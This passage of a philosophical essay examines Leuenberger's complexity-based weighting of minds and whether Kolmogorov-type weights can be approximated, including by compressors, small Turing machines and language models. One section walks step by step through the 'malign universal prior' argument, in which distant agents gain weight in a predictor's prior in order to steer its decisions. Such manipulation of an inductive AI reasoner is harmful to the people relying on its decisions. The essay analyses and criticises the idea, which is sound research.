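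He also argues that measurements could not serve as evidence if identical experiences counted only once. The cosmic background radiation has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin, but in a large enough universe some observers will measure 3.1 by mistake. Our own measurement is evidence for 2.7 because correct measurements are more common than mistaken ones. If we counted each distinct experience only once, the two results could be equally common.

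Bostrom then imagines splitting one computer into two by picturing a plane running lengthwise through each wire, inserting an insulating sheet along the plane, and finally moving the halves apart. In his view, the second mind appears when the insulation goes in, because each half then works independently. Before that, if the upper half of a wire were blocked, the current would flow around the blockage through the lower half.

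The change can also be gradual. Suppose a computer's logic gates each have a 99% chance of giving the right output, and by luck they make no mistakes while the computer runs a conscious program. Then suppose the gates become less and less reliable until their outputs are pure chance, with an equally lucky run each time. By the end of the series nothing is running the program, but the mind doesn't suddenly disappear at any point. Bostrom suggests that the number of minds falls smoothly, so a machine could contain 0.85 of a mind. A pain that fell from 1 unit to 0.3 would feel the same, but there would be less of it, much as there is less pain when one person suffers than when two do.

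This supports Leuenberger's assumption that quantity can vary on its own, but not his way of measuring it. Bostrom's quantity depends on reliability and on what the parts would do in other circumstances. It does not depend on the length of a decoder, so a reliable computer running convoluted software can still contain a whole mind. The substrate factor, by contrast, depends only on what actually happens. Inserting the insulation does not change any current, so it need not change the weight, although Bostrom would count two minds instead of one.

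Christiano reached a different verdict on a similar case, in which a computer two atoms thick splits into two computers that are each one atom thick. On his account, the thick computer already has two descriptions, one for each layer, so the split makes no difference. Carlsmith objects that a simulated person should then pay a lot to move to thicker wires, even though they would never notice the change.

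If a locator picks points in space at random, a machine ten times as large in every direction could have 1,000 times the weight. Likewise, if a machine runs 1,000 times more slowly, each mind-state lasts 1,000 times as long, so a randomly picked moment is 1,000 times more likely to fall within it. One subjective minute of pain on the slower machine would then count as much as 1,000 on the faster one. Leuenberger's theory has no penalty for running time that could offset this.

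The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* leaves open whether the value of an experience depends on its objective or felt duration. A locator that picks a random moment would make objective duration count, while one that numbers a mind's states in order would make both size and speed irrelevant. It seems odd for an ethical question like this to depend on which locating program is shortest, which nobody knows.

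### An encrypted mind

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting them. Suppose a computer simulating a person switches to this method at noon. The person's thoughts continue as before, and anyone with the key can still read their answers. But if the decoder has to contain a 256-bit key, the weight of the person's mind-states falls by a factor of $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$. If less weight means less consciousness, the person loses almost all consciousness at noon without noticing.

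The real loss may be smaller, because programs can run for as long as they like at no cost:

- The decoder can try all $2^{256}$ keys and keep the one that reveals a mind.
- It can read the key from wherever the owner stored it. Since $\varphi$ contains the whole history, destroying the key later makes no difference.
- If the simulation receives no input from outside, the program can read the last unencrypted state and compute what the person would experience next.

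The method that takes the fewest bits largely determines the weight. If even that method takes 50 extra bits, the weight falls by a factor of about $10^{15}$. If the third method takes the fewest, the person's afternoon has about the same weight whether the computer keeps running in encrypted form or the owner switches it off at noon.

Neither result is easy to accept. Encrypting the mind makes it harder for others to read but doesn't remove any of its thoughts. Excluding minds in walls doesn't justify the penalty either, since a 256-bit key is tiny compared with a mind-state of $10^{16}$ bits.

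### Minds that engineers could exploit

Leuenberger's earlier paper draws a practical conclusion from the substrate factor. Let $a$ be your mind-state and $b$ that of a synthetic mind. One way to read $b$ out of the physical history is to read out $a$ first and then compute $b$ from it, so

$$K(b\mid\varphi) \le K(a\mid\varphi) + K(b\mid a) + O(1).$$

Leuenberger's formula for the weight implies that $w(b\mid a)$ is at most about $m(b\mid\varphi)/m(a\mid\varphi)$. If $b$ takes 100 more bits to read out than $a$, its weight for you is at most about $2^{-100}$. Replacing $a$ with its shortest program $a^*$, as the corrected formula requires, loosens this bound by a logarithmic term.

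Leuenberger concludes that engineers could design hardware with a substrate factor so low that people could fully exploit the minds running on it. In the 2021 essay, Leuenberger considers someone who makes many virtual copies of themselves to do tedious work. If the substrate factor is low enough, they need not worry about the copies. But until someone has built such hardware and calculated its substrate factor, Leuenberger would give synthetic minds appropriate rights.

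Leuenberger's condition is much harder to meet than it sounds. Engineers can show that a substrate factor is high by finding a short decoder, but because lower bounds on complexity are so limited, they generally could not rule out a short decoder that everyone had missed. If the condition is taken literally, the minds might keep their rights forever.

A moderately low factor would not be enough for the owners anyway. If each synthetic mind counts for $2^{-20}$ as much as a person and the weights add up, $2^{30}$ of them together count for about a thousand people. The owners would need a far lower factor, or a locator under which the number of minds makes no difference.

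The claim also fails as ethics, even if someone could calculate the factor. By this claim, an owner could remove nearly all of a mind's moral weight by encrypting it, without changing how it thinks or what it says about its pain, and could do the same to an uploaded human. Leuenberger could reply that the mind has less experience after encryption, but this reply again moves from probability to consciousness, and neither the analogy with places A and B nor the two doors supports that step.

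### Observations that someone has made easy to find

The opposite manipulation is possible too. Anything that makes a mind easier to locate, such as a huge sign beside it, could increase its weight. In 2016 Christiano argued that civilisations in other universes might use this effect to influence anyone who makes decisions with the universal prior. Mark Xu sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*:

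1. Some very short programs compute universes in which intelligent agents evolve.
2. The agents discover that their universe has a short program, so whatever they write in an easily specified place has a substantial effect on the universal prior.
3. They look for other universes in which someone uses the prior for important decisions, and they write out the observations that this person will make.
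4. Accurate predictions increase their program's share of the weight. When an important decision comes, they change the prediction to serve their own aims.

Xu illustrates the second step with a program that simulates our universe and, every hour starting in 2100, outputs a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon. We could choose that program's output by moving iron.

Such a detour need not be longer than a program that computes our world directly, because the direct program also has to locate the right observer and decode what that observer sees. The agents can work this out for themselves, so their program need not contain the instructions. Xu estimates that a universe based on the Game of Life, a simple grid of cells, would need about 16 bytes for its rules, its starting pattern and a way to read its output. For universes with intelligent agents in general, he suggests a range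 of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

The agents also gain by ignoring cases that don't interest them. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a reference machine that suits them, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases gains them a factor of $10^9$ to $10^12$, or about 30 to 40 bits. The 16 bytes amount to 128 bits, whereas UDASSA's rough estimate for locating and reading a mind was up to 1,330. All these numbers are guesses, but they suggest that the description that goes through the agents could be shorter, though the agents must still divide their predictions among all the decisions they care about.

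According to a review published with Xu's essay, the same cost is the source of the problem. An agent that looks for the simplest explanation of its observations needs "bridge rules" to connect a world with what the agent sees. The manipulators' program has an advantage because its bridge rules take fewer bits. By the review's argument, the problem should therefore affect any sufficiently powerful agent that reasons this way, even if it doesn't use Solomonoff induction.

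Critics have questioned whether the agents could carry out the plan. The agents can't tell from inside their universe which events the program reads out, so they would be sending messages without knowing whether anyone receives them. Christiano replies that they could use many simple channels at once. He expects far more read-out rules to pick up one of these deliberate signals than to happen to record a particular camera on Earth.

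*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) raises a different difficulty. The universal prior is uncomputable, so agents in a computable universe cannot simulate someone who uses it. They could simulate someone who uses an approximation, but a practical approximation would favour fast programs, and the program containing these agents has to run a whole universe before it predicts anything. If they simulate a person whose computer is running their own universe, the simulation also lags behind, and the moment they wanted to influence may already be in their past.

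A reader replied that one can influence a process without reproducing it. An expert who advises a government can guess how it will choose between advisers without building a copy of it. The author answered that small departures from an ideal sometimes have large effects, as when a thin layer of slow air next to a wing changes how the wing behaves. The reader's reply shows that manipulation doesn't require an exact simulation, but not that the agents could predict a distant decision well enough to benefit from it.

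Penalising slow programs might not solve the problem. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers a "speed prior", which penalises programs for their running time as well as their length and might reduce the influence of simulated civilisations. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* expresses doubt that this would be enough, because a program could reason abstractly about the probability that Earth is in a kind of zoo without computing the universe around it.

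*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* gives the argument some credence, with many reservations. A commenter on the post suggests that the problem may be more about decisions than beliefs. If you firmly refuse to do what the manipulators want, they have no reason to spend resources on influencing your prior. This could deter manipulators who can predict your refusal, but you would have to recognise which predictions come from them.

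Such manipulators would have little interest in most people's mind-states, since hardly anyone makes decisions with the universal prior. An agent that followed Leuenberger's theory would be an exception, and it would be easier to manipulate than an ordinary predictor. Manipulators must make a long series of correct predictions before they can influence a predictor, but to influence Leuenberger's agent they only need to write its present mind-state on the tape, along with any other mind-states they want it to care about, because observations cannot correct the weights of those states.

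## Whether any of these weights can be computed

Most of the bit counts in these arguments are guesses or invented figures. Leuenberger hopes future researchers will replace them with calculated ones. Since $K$ is uncomputable, those would be approximations, which are of little use unless we know roughly how far off they can be.

### Estimates with no known error

A computer can approach $K(x)$ from above and $m(x)$ from below, but no fixed amount of computing guarantees a given accuracy for all strings, as *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) shows. If a computer runs every candidate program for a trillion steps, its estimate of $K(x)$ will still be more than a million bits too high for infinitely many strings.

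He also reports that, for any string of $n$ bits, a computer can produce a list of roughly $n^2$ programs that includes one that outputs the string and is within a constant number of bits of the shortest possible length. But the list doesn't show which program that is. For a brain state of $10^{16}$ bits, the list would have around $10^{32}$ entries.

The normalised information distance is even harder to compute, because it divides one uncomputable number by another. Terwijn, Torenvliet and Vitányi (2009), in *Nonapproximablity of the Normalized Information Distance*, prove that no method that approaches its result from above can stay within $(\log n)/n$ of the distance for all strings of $n$ bits, which is about 0.01 for strings of 1,000 bits. They also prove that no method that approaches its result from below can stay within 1/2.

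*The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated* (Bauwens and Blinnikov, 2020) extends the limit of 1/2 to both directions. No method that approximates the distance only from above or only from below can guarantee an error smaller than 1/2. On a suitable reference machine the distance always lies between 0 and 1, so always answering 1/2 gives an error of at most 1/2.

Suppose a method that works from below always ended up within 0.4 of the true distance. We could then search the strings of a given length $n$ for the first pair whose estimate reaches 1/2. The search would succeed, because unrelated patternless strings are at a distance of about 1. But the search is a short program that produces both strings from $n$, so either string is easy to compute from the other and their true distance is close to 0. The estimate is off by nearly 1/2, which is more than the 0.4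 we assumed.

Estimates that may move both up and down can converge on the distance. But Bauwens and Blinnikov prove that, for some pairs of strings, any such estimates must change direction at least on the order of $n/\log n$ times. Even after a run of improving estimates, the next one may therefore reverse the trend.

### Replacing K with a real compressor

The most widely used substitute replaces $K(x)$ with $C(x)$, the length of the file that an ordinary compression program produces from $x$. Writing $ab$ for the two files joined together, the normalised compression distance is

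$$\mathrm{NCD}(a,b) = \frac{C(ab) - \min\{C(a), C(b)\}}{\max\{C(a), C(b)\}}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ compress to 600 and 500 kilobytes, and the joined file compresses to 700, the distance is $(700-500)/600 \approx 0.33$. Researchers have applied the method to genomes, music, network traffic and hurricane forecasting. According to Terwijn and colleagues, it was competitive overall in tests on major collections of time series, and superior at detecting anomalies and grouping data of mixed kinds.

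Vitányi states that these successes assume natural data contain mainly regularities that a good compressor can find, and no hidden constructs such as the digits of $\pi$. When the assumption fails, the error can be as large as possible. Terwijn and colleagues use pairs of strings that differ in exactly the bits marked by a mask, which a short program generates. A program of constant length can therefore turn either string into the other. But if the mask takes long enough to generate, any method with a fixed computable time limit will treat the strings as almost unrelated.

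Compressors are poorly suited to comparing mind-states. By the rough figures used earlier, two people in a deterministic universe are at a normalised distance of about 0.002, because a single program for the laws of physics generates both brains. No compressor will find that program from two brain scans. A compressor would find some repeated patterns and encode the remaining differences as new information, so its estimate of the distance would be far too high.

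### Running every small machine

The coding theorem method estimates $m$ by running all Turing machines of a given small size on a blank tape and recording how often they output each string. It takes the negative logarithm of that frequency as the string's complexity.

Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues covered all $2.66 \times 10^{13}$ Turing machines with five internal states and two symbols in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012). They used symmetries to avoid running many of the machines and stopped the rest after 500 steps. The computation took 18 days on 25 processors and produced 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to 11 bits. Of the runs that halted, 0.41% produced 0000 and 0.34% produced 0001, which gives these strings complexities of 7.93 and 8.19 bits.

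The 500-step cut-off probably had little effect on the results, since only 50 machines in a sample of 12.3 billion halted between step 500 and step 5,000. Adding a sixth state would multiply the number of machines by about 3,600, so the same computers would take about 180 years.

These experiments are the best available evidence on how much the choice of machine matters in practice. For the 1,832 strings that four-state machines also produce, the rankings by four-state and five-state machines have a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical order. Other comparisons use different kinds of machine:

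- *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) compares two-state Turing machines with the simplest cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update according to their neighbours, on strings of 2 to 12 bits.
- Zenil and Delahaye (2009), in *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World*, sampled 2,000 Turing machines, 2,000 cellular automata and 2,000 tag systems, which repeatedly delete symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end. They report statistical correlations between the frequencies of short patterns in the outputs.
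- *Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution* (2017) finds similar distributions even for models of computation that are less powerful than Turing machines.

So machines that people consider natural tend to rank short strings similarly by simplicity. This is partly because longer strings are rarer on almost any machine. Also, none of these machines was designed to give different results, as Leike and Hutter's were. Even when the rankings are similar, the weights can differ greatly. The complexities from four-state and five-state machines differ by up to 5 bits for a single string, so the gap between two strings could change by up to 10 bits, which would change their relative weight by a factor of about 1,000.

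Vitányi objects that the method ignores the constant in the coding theorem. He puts that constant at much more than 100 bits, while the estimated complexities are at most a few dozen bits. The objection is serious for estimating $K$ but matters less for mind-state weights, which use $m$ directly. However, five-state machines supply only a tiny sample of the programs that $m$ sums over.

*A Computable Measure of Algorithmic Probability by Finite Approximations* (2015) replaces the simple count with a computable approximation to $m$ and estimates its error. Vitányi replies that the weights in the paper's formula, as he reads it, sum to infinity.

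The method's defenders now describe it more modestly. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, present it as an approximation within a stated class of machines and a stated running time. They recommend cutting longer objects into short blocks and combining the estimates. This can miss patterns that span blocks, and in the worst case the result is no better than ordinary statistical entropy.

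### Drawing environments at random

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) shows how to estimate the Legg-Hutter score without computing any complexities. When a program's bits are chosen at random, shorter programs turn up more often, in the proportion that the score's weights require. An agent's average reward over many environments drawn this way therefore estimates its score.

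The environments were programs in BF, a language with eight symbols, plus an added instruction that writes a random symbol. Each environment could compute for up to 1,000 steps per turn, and about 90% of programs stayed within that limit. Most agents faced 10,000 programs per test. Over 100,000 turns, the agents ranked as expected. An agent that acted at random scored zero, and one that only tracked the average reward of each action did better. Several versions of a standard learning algorithm scored higher still, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, scored highest. In shorter tests, MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learned slowly.

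The results hardly changed when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols on the tape or allowed more computing time. They tried only one programming language, though, and they say others need testing.

Random sampling works here because every environment returns a reward within fixed limits, so each draw contributes to the average. The weight of a mind-state, however, is the fraction of randomly drawn programs that output one particular string. If that fraction is $2^{-100}$, it takes about $10^{30}$ draws on average to find one such program.

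### The dispute over language models

Language models are far better predictors than anything these older methods produced, and some researchers regard them as approximations to Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), by Wan and Mei, builds a family of programs from a trained model. Each program contains a compressed version of a text and uses the model's predictions to unpack it. The better the model predicts the text, the shorter the program. Adding up the weights of these programs gives a computable quantity $\overline{M}(x)$, and after a long text of $t$ tokens (words or parts of words)

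$$\overline{M}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}) \approx \frac{t^2}{4(t+1)^2}\,P_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}),$$

where $P_\theta$ is the model's own prediction. The fraction is the same for every possible next token, so it disappears when one rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

This connects the model to $\overline{M}$, but the theorem also requires $\overline{M}$ to be close to $M$. Zenil and colleagues point out that the construction guarantees only that $\overline{M}(x) \le M(x)$, because it leaves out all other programs. Lower bounds on two numbers barely constrain their ratio. Suppose $\overline{M}$ gives the continuations $x0$ and $x1$ a weight of 0.001 each, while $M$ gives them 0.1 and 0.001. After rescaling, the probability of a 0 is 50% under $\overline{M}$ and 99% under $M$.

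Zenil and colleagues also argue that the next-token prediction objective rewards a model for matching its training data and does not weight programs by length. They accept that a network could still learn to do something like Solomonoff induction.

They tested this on 26 models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, using sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They compared the models with a simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.1 can never fall more than $\log 10 \approx 3.32$ bits behind it. On its worst sequence of 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 digits, three models levelled off about 7 to 13 bits behind, while three others kept falling further behind.

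The deficits that keep growing are evidence against those models, though 256 digits can't show that they will grow forever. The three models whose deficits settled behave like a mixture that gives the code a weight between about $2^{-7}$ and $2^{-13}$. Solomonoff's theory allows this because it requires only that some constant exists. The test therefore rules out one particular mixture more clearly than it rules out every approximation to a universal one.

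A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that a predictor can compress data well without finding the program that produced it. Each predictor was given 16 bits from each of 48 simple generators and had to predict the next 64. A statistical compressor had a much lower log loss on the next bit than a small neural network, but both got only about 54% of the 64 bits right. Methods that searched an explicit list of 11,250 generators did better. One that gave equal weight to every generator matching the data got 75% right, and another that weighted them by program length got 65%.

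Other researchers use a language model only to suggest hypotheses. In *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, Barber, Young and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a set of small grid puzzles and asked for six possible rules behind each. They then weighted each rule by multiplying its accuracy by a brevity score. The brevity score falls linearly from 1 for the shortest rule to 0 for the longest, so the longest rule gets no weight even if it is the only correct one. They acknowledge that the method isn't universal, and that no scoring can help if the language model doesn't suggest the right rule.

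### What a mind-state weight would need

Leuenberger calls the search for efficient approximations "the grand challenge". He wants answers that are probably approximately correct, meaning they are very likely to be close to the truth. He expects this to require a new line of research combining fundamental physics, theoretical computer science and neurophysiology. He suggests the reward could be certainty about whether we live in a simulation and whether people may exploit synthetic minds.

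The calculation would need at least three things that nobody has. The first is a complete physical theory, written as a program that generates the history of the universe $\varphi$. The second is a format for mind-states that specifies how much detail they include. The third is the shortest program that reads a given mind-state out of $\varphi$.

Even a proposed program would be almost impossible to check. An upper bound on the complexity of your mind-state requires a program that outputs exactly that string. To confirm that a program of 161,330 bits does so, we would have to run it, and Leuenberger notes that $\varphi$ is too large for any real computer's memory. An approximate simulation would not work, because a small error in the physics would produce a different string. The upper bounds we can confirm come from compressing a brain scan, and they are many orders of magnitude too high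 if Leuenberger is right about the shortest program.

"Probably approximately correct" answers also need some knowledge of where the data come from. If we know that coin flips produced a string, its complexity is almost certainly close to its length. Vitányi cites a more general result that, for data from a known class of sources, the probability of an error above $k$ bits falls exponentially with $k$. For mind-states, the source is the physical universe together with a rule for reading out minds, which is what the calculation was supposed to find.

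### Why two upper bounds do not bound a difference

Suppose researchers overcame all these obstacles and could search for programs that read out mind-states. Leuenberger's applications compare weights, so they depend on the difference between two complexities. The table shows an imaginary search for the shortest programs for two mind-states, $b$ and $c$.

| Time spent searching | Shortest program found for $b$ | Shortest program found for $c$ | Apparent result |
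|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1,000 bits | 1,020 bits | $b$ has $2^{20}$ times the weight of $c$ |
| One year | 990 bits | 940 bits | $c$ has $2^{50}$ times the weight of $b$ |
| Ten years | 900 bits | 935 bits | $b$ has $2^{35}$ times the weight of $c$ |

Both upper bounds improve at every stage, yet the verdict changes twice. After ten years the researchers know that $K(b) \le 900$ and $K(c) \le 935$. The true values could be 900 and 300, or 300 and 935, so the ratio of the weights could be anywhere from $2^{-600}$ to $2^{635}$, or outside that range. Only lower bounds could narrow the range, and there is no general method for finding them.

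No method can approach $K(c) - K(b)$ from above for every pair of strings, and none can approach it from below. Suppose a method worked from above. If we fixed $c$ as the empty string, whose complexity is a constant, the method would approach $K(b)$ from below, which is impossible. Exchanging $b$ and $c$ rules out a method that works from below. The same proof excludes one-sided methods that are allowed any fixed error, such as 10 bits.

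The two errors would cancel if they were equal. That could roughly happen for two human brains, if a better description of neurons shortened both programs by the same amount. It is much less likely for a brain and a computer, which is the comparison that matters for the simulation argument and for the rights of synthetic minds. Engineers design computers and have complete documentation for them, while neuroscientists are still working out how brains store information. The first decoders for computers would therefore probably be closer to the shortest possible length than the first decoders for brains. An early estimate could favour simulated minds simply because people understand their hardware better.

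Limiting the computing time would make the weights computable, but it would also change them. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. They designed it for choosing training data and estimate it from how quickly a neural network's errors fall during training. They drop $K$ because it assumes unlimited computation. For example, a short program can produce a long pseudorandom string, so $K$ is small, but the string looks like pure noise to an observer who has limited time and doesn't know the seed.

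A weight for mind-states based on limited computation would depend on the limit. The encrypted mind of the previous section would look like noise to anyone without the key, unless the limit were loose enough for a decoder to try every key. Any limit that a real computer could meet would also exclude programs that compute the whole history of the universe. Without those programs, Leuenberger could not assume that your mind-state and a stranger's share most of their description.
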